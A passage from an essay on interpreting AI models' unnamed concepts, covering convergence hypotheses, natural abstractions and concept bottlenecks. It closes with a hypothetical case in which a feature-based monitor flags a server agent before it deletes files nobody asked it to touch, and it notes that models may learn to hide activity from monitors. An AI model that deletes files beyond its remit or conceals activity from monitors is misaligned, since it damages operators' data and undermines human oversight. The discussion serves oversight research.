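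Requiring words is therefore right for decisions about people but too strict for research. Refusing to study a feature until somebody can name it will not stop the model from using it. Researchers can instead limit their claims. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of a model an analysis covered, for example by reporting that no deception circuit appeared among the top-scoring 10 per cent of connections, rather than that none exists. Claims about an unnamed feature should likewise state the model version, the kinds of input and the size of the effect.

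### Whether a long paraphrase is enough

People, including specialists, often extend their knowledge by combining existing words rather than coining new ones. On one view, researchers therefore need better ways to translate a model's concepts into ordinary language, and nobody understands a concept that nobody can describe. Past results support this view. One sentence can describe Claude's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and a formula can describe the circles in a network that does modular addition. A failure to find words may also come from a limitation of the tool. For example, the Jacobian lens cannot show "blackmail" because the word takes more than one token.

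Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, although the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that a paragraph is too long to repeat at every mention and does not combine with other words as a single word does. This is sensible for concepts that can be described, but it makes the disagreement about convenience. The harder cases are concepts that no available paraphrase captures.

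The AlphaZero concept behind the bishop detour and the quiet queen move has no word in human language. Schut and colleagues' summary of it would also fit many other chess plans. They could make the summary more accurate by adding positions with AlphaZero's move in each, but after enough additions, a reader would be learning from these examples and hardly at all from the words.

A new word would not help that reader either. Somebody who had learned the concept could talk about "a super_chess_37 before castling", and another player who had studied the same positions would understand. Anyone else would learn only that a concept exists. A word is short and can be combined with other words, but this helps only people who already have the concept, however they got it.

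Neither existing words nor new ones are enough in every case. But a concept that today's paraphrases fail to capture may still be paraphrased later. The Jacobian counterexample also looked inexplicable until mathematicians restated it in familiar terms.

### Whether models will converge on one picture of the world

Hewitt and colleagues also discuss and reject a more hopeful position, that larger models might close the remaining gap between their concepts and ours. On this view, the overlap seems to be growing, since language models once struggled to produce a coherent paragraph and now write good code and poetry. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect something similar in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

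Huh and colleagues argue that a representation good enough for many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and networks in general tend to favour simple solutions. They also cite evidence that networks' representations partly match those in the brain. In one of their studies, models trained only on text arranged colours much as human vision does.

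Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's activation space and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's. The score was the fraction of neighbours that matched. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong agreement. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but it means the models shared an average of only 1.6 of every ten neighbours.

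*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured it. Certain similarity scores rise when networks get wider, even if the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, so the score rises with depth, just as the highest of 100 dice rolls tends to beat the highest of two.

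Their correction is to shuffle the data so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, and to repeat the whole comparison many times. If τ is a score that only about 5 per cent of shuffled comparisons exceed, and the maximum possible score is 1, a real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 when τ is 0.30, and a pair of large ones scores 0.60 when τ is 0.53. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.15, so nearly all the apparent convergence was due to size.

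Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in the data at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Items had similar neighbours in both models, but the distances between them differed. For example, two models might both place a cat closer to a lion than to a lorry, but the lorry might be twice as far from the cat as the lion is in one model and fifty times as far in the other.

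Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, clarify the disagreement by ranking standards of agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the strongest standard, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

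For an overseer, it matters even more which part of the computation converges. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mostly in how they processed their inputs, and much less in the later steps that produce a decision. Networks with random weights were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity between trained models must come from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores may reflect spurious correlations unless researchers also show how each system uses what it represents.

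Pierucci and colleagues point out that even if two models converged on the same distinction, people might still have no concept for it. Image classifiers may already have converged on the tiny patterns in adversarial examples, which people can barely detect. Huh and colleagues note that a model trained for a narrow purpose may use shortcuts that no general model would share, and that researchers who want AI to resemble people may have produced some of the convergence themselves.

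### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth claims in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most details of any part of the world have no effect far away. To predict how a pot of hot water will warm a kitchen, for example, we need its volume and temperature but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth suggests that most human concepts are short summaries like these, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones because the world determines which information is worth keeping.

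In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and David Lorell state conditions under which two minds' categories would have to match. Suppose both minds sort flowers into groups by four measurements. Once we know a flower's group, learning one measurement should not help us predict the others. We should be able to identify the group while ignoring any single measurement. Both minds must also make the same predictions about new flowers.

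They tested this by running a grouping program twice, from different starting points, on a standard dataset of about 150 irises. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The groups therefore matched well but imperfectly. This was a very easy test, because both runs used the same program and the same flowers.

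The theorem's last condition, agreement on predictions, is the hardest for superhuman models to meet. AlphaZero is useful to grandmasters because it judges positions better than they do, so its predictions differ from theirs and the theorem does not apply. Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to handle even approximate agreement on predictions. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between humans and models.

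Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, basically rejects the hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. One example is "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment and an AI may have nothing like human effort. He also includes human values and corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it. Wentworth later answered that an AI might well have a human-like idea of "easy to understand" for predicting people, but would not use it in its own thinking as people do.

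The two agree on more than the post's title suggests. On either view, an overseer who finds a familiar concept inside a model still has to check how the model uses it. The hypothesis is also most plausible for physical objects and least plausible for the concepts overseers care about most, such as corrigibility.

### Building a model around human concepts

Developers could avoid unnamed concepts by building models that have to use named ones. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores the input for a list of concepts that people chose in advance, and another part computes the answer from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and his co-workers gave the design its name in 2020. They used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from signs such as bone spurs, and to identify birds from properties such as wing colour. One way to train such a model is to minimize

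(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score, and the grade will change to match. An applicant who was refused a loan could dispute a decision from such a model in much the same way.

The design takes a lot of work because people have to choose the concepts and usually label the training examples for each one. Labeling 10,000 pictures for 100 concepts requires a million labels. If the list of concepts omits something the task requires, the model will be less accurate unless it bypasses the bottleneck.

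A concept's score can carry information beyond the concept it names, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two species of bird both have yellow wings, but the model gives "yellow wings" a score of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The second part of the network can use that difference to tell the species apart, while a person reading either score sees only that the wings are probably yellow. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit of information, but a score from 0 to 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values and can carry almost 10 bits, so a single score could hold about as much information as ten yes-or-no concepts. Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this, but it often lowers accuracy, and the model can still learn to answer "yes" in the wrong cases if that helps it reach the right final answer.

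Leakage brings back the original problem in a worse form, because the unnamed information now has a familiar label. Overseers can look for leakage by replacing the model's scores for the named concepts with correct human labels. If the model's answers get worse, the scores probably carried information besides those concepts.

A bottleneck also excludes whatever people do not already know. If AlphaZero had been forced to choose its moves using only king safety, material and the other ideas in chess books, the grandmasters would have had less to learn from it. For a language model, nobody could write a complete list of the concepts it needs. Bottlenecks make the most sense for narrow decisions about people, where the list is short and those affected deserve reasons.

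Barez and colleagues describe a less restrictive approach, in which developers limit how many of a network's connections or neurons can take part in a computation at once. This makes individual features easier to isolate without specifying what they mean, so an unnamed concept could remain but would be easier to find. For agents that communicate, the work on language drift suggests adding training constraints that keep their messages close to ordinary grammar and meaning. People could then read the messages, but an agent could still respond to them in ways that the words do not explain.

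### How far the comparison with fieldwork holds

Overseers can run controlled experiments that ethnographers could not. Evans-Pritchard could not make the same granary fall again with different people underneath it, but an overseer can run a model on the same prompt a thousand times, change one word, or suppress one feature, and see what happens.

But ethnographers share a human body and daily life with the people they study. Renato Rosaldo's own bereavement helped him understand the rage in Ilongot grief, but nothing that happens to overseers will give them that kind of insight into a feature. The Ilongot could also tell Rosaldo when he had misunderstood them.

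A model will reply to an interpretation that an overseer proposes, but its reply is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues report that some models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations, without training for the task. But Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. Overseers should treat a model's correction as a hypothesis and test it by steering.

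The success of ethnography may also make us too optimistic about learning a model's concepts. Every category an ethnographer meets is one that people have already learned, usually as children. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children can pick up a word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. They could not do this if every arbitrary grouping of what they see were a candidate, so they must be choosing from a fairly small set. Evans-Pritchard could be sure that people were able to learn *mangu*, even though it was foreign to him, but we have no such assurance about a model's concept.

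Models trained on human text fall somewhere between a foreign community and a completely alien mind. They have no body or childhood, but they learned from the writing of people who had both. This is why Jones and colleagues could explain so much of the Bing transcript with ordinary rules of politeness. Comparing a model to a foreign community is less helpful when it learns from other kinds of data, such as the output of the electronic noses that Pierucci and colleagues mention, which record how an array of gas sensors responds to a chemical over time. An American who has no word for the smell of old dwellings can walk into one with a Jahai speaker and smell what the Jahai word refers to, but nobody can experience a pattern of sensor voltages this way.

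An ethnographer's knowledge of a language may last a lifetime, but a developer may replace a model within months. Barez and colleagues note that what researchers learn about one model's internal representations may not apply to another. An overseer who spends weeks learning a concept from examples may therefore have to check whether the next version still uses it.

### Acting on an alarm that nobody can explain

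Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. In testing, researchers found an unnamed feature that is often active shortly before the agent deletes files nobody asked it to touch. The feature recurs across training runs, and suppressing it prevents more of these deletions than suppressing matched features does. Nobody can say what it represents, because it is also active at other times that seem to have nothing in common. The feature then becomes active one night while the agent is working.

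Barez and colleagues describe a monitor that pauses a model, records what triggered the alarm and calls for human review. The features in their example have names, such as "explosives" and "potassium nitrate", so the reviewer knows what to look for. If a feature has no name, the reviewer's decision depends much more on how often the alarm has been right.

If the danger is rare, even a good alarm's alerts will usually be false. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 tasks would end in a harmful deletion. The company can set the alarm to go off at a low level of activation or only at a high one.

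| Alarm level | Harmful tasks caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 harmless tasks | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Logging every alarm at the low level takes almost no resources and builds up a collection of cases. Pausing the agent at that level would interrupt 11 harmless tasks for each harmful one. If a reviewer can recognize a planned deletion once the agent stops, pausing is worthwhile only where a harmful deletion would do more damage than 11 needless pauses. Deleting a company's only copy of its records clearly would. For temporary files, the company could log the low alarms and pause only for the high ones, but it would then miss half of the harmful deletions.

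While the agent is paused, a person can investigate without knowing what the feature means. They can read the commands the agent was about to run, which may be enough to tell whether the alarm was justified. They can also restart copies of the task from the same point in an isolated system, some with this feature suppressed and others with different features suppressed by the same amount. If the agent usually deletes files when other features are suppressed but rarely when this one is, the alarm probably detected something that mattered. If no copy deletes anything, the alarm was probably false.

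An investigation may also end with a description of the concept. After fifty false alarms, the reviewers might notice that most involved expired passwords, and the feature might turn out to concern situations in which the agent has lost access to something. Researchers could then test that description on new cases. Until somebody finds a description, the examples in the log are the best material for teaching reviewers to recognize the concept.

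Sometimes the company should not act on the alarm. If it has just installed a new version of the model, or moved the agent from maintaining servers to answering customers, the alarm's past record is weak evidence of how often it will be right. Monitoring tools can also fail without visible signs, so the company has to keep comparing alarms with outcomes, including for a sample of tasks that set off no alarm. The absence of an alarm does not show that a task is safe, because even the low setting misses ten of every hundred harmful deletions.

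Developers should also be wary of training a model to keep the feature inactive. Barez and colleagues warn that models may learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor. The agent might keep deleting files through another internal mechanism, and the company could no longer use the feature to detect it. If the feature had a name, reviewers would at least know what kind of behaviour to look for afterwards.

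The company should be most reluctant to act when the consequences would fall on a person. If the feature becomes active during a customer's conversation, pausing the agent inconveniences the customer slightly, and staff can explain the delay honestly. Closing the customer's account would be a penalty that staff couldn't explain. Similarly, airport staff open a suitcase because a sniffer dog sat down beside it, but what they find inside determines what happens to the owner.
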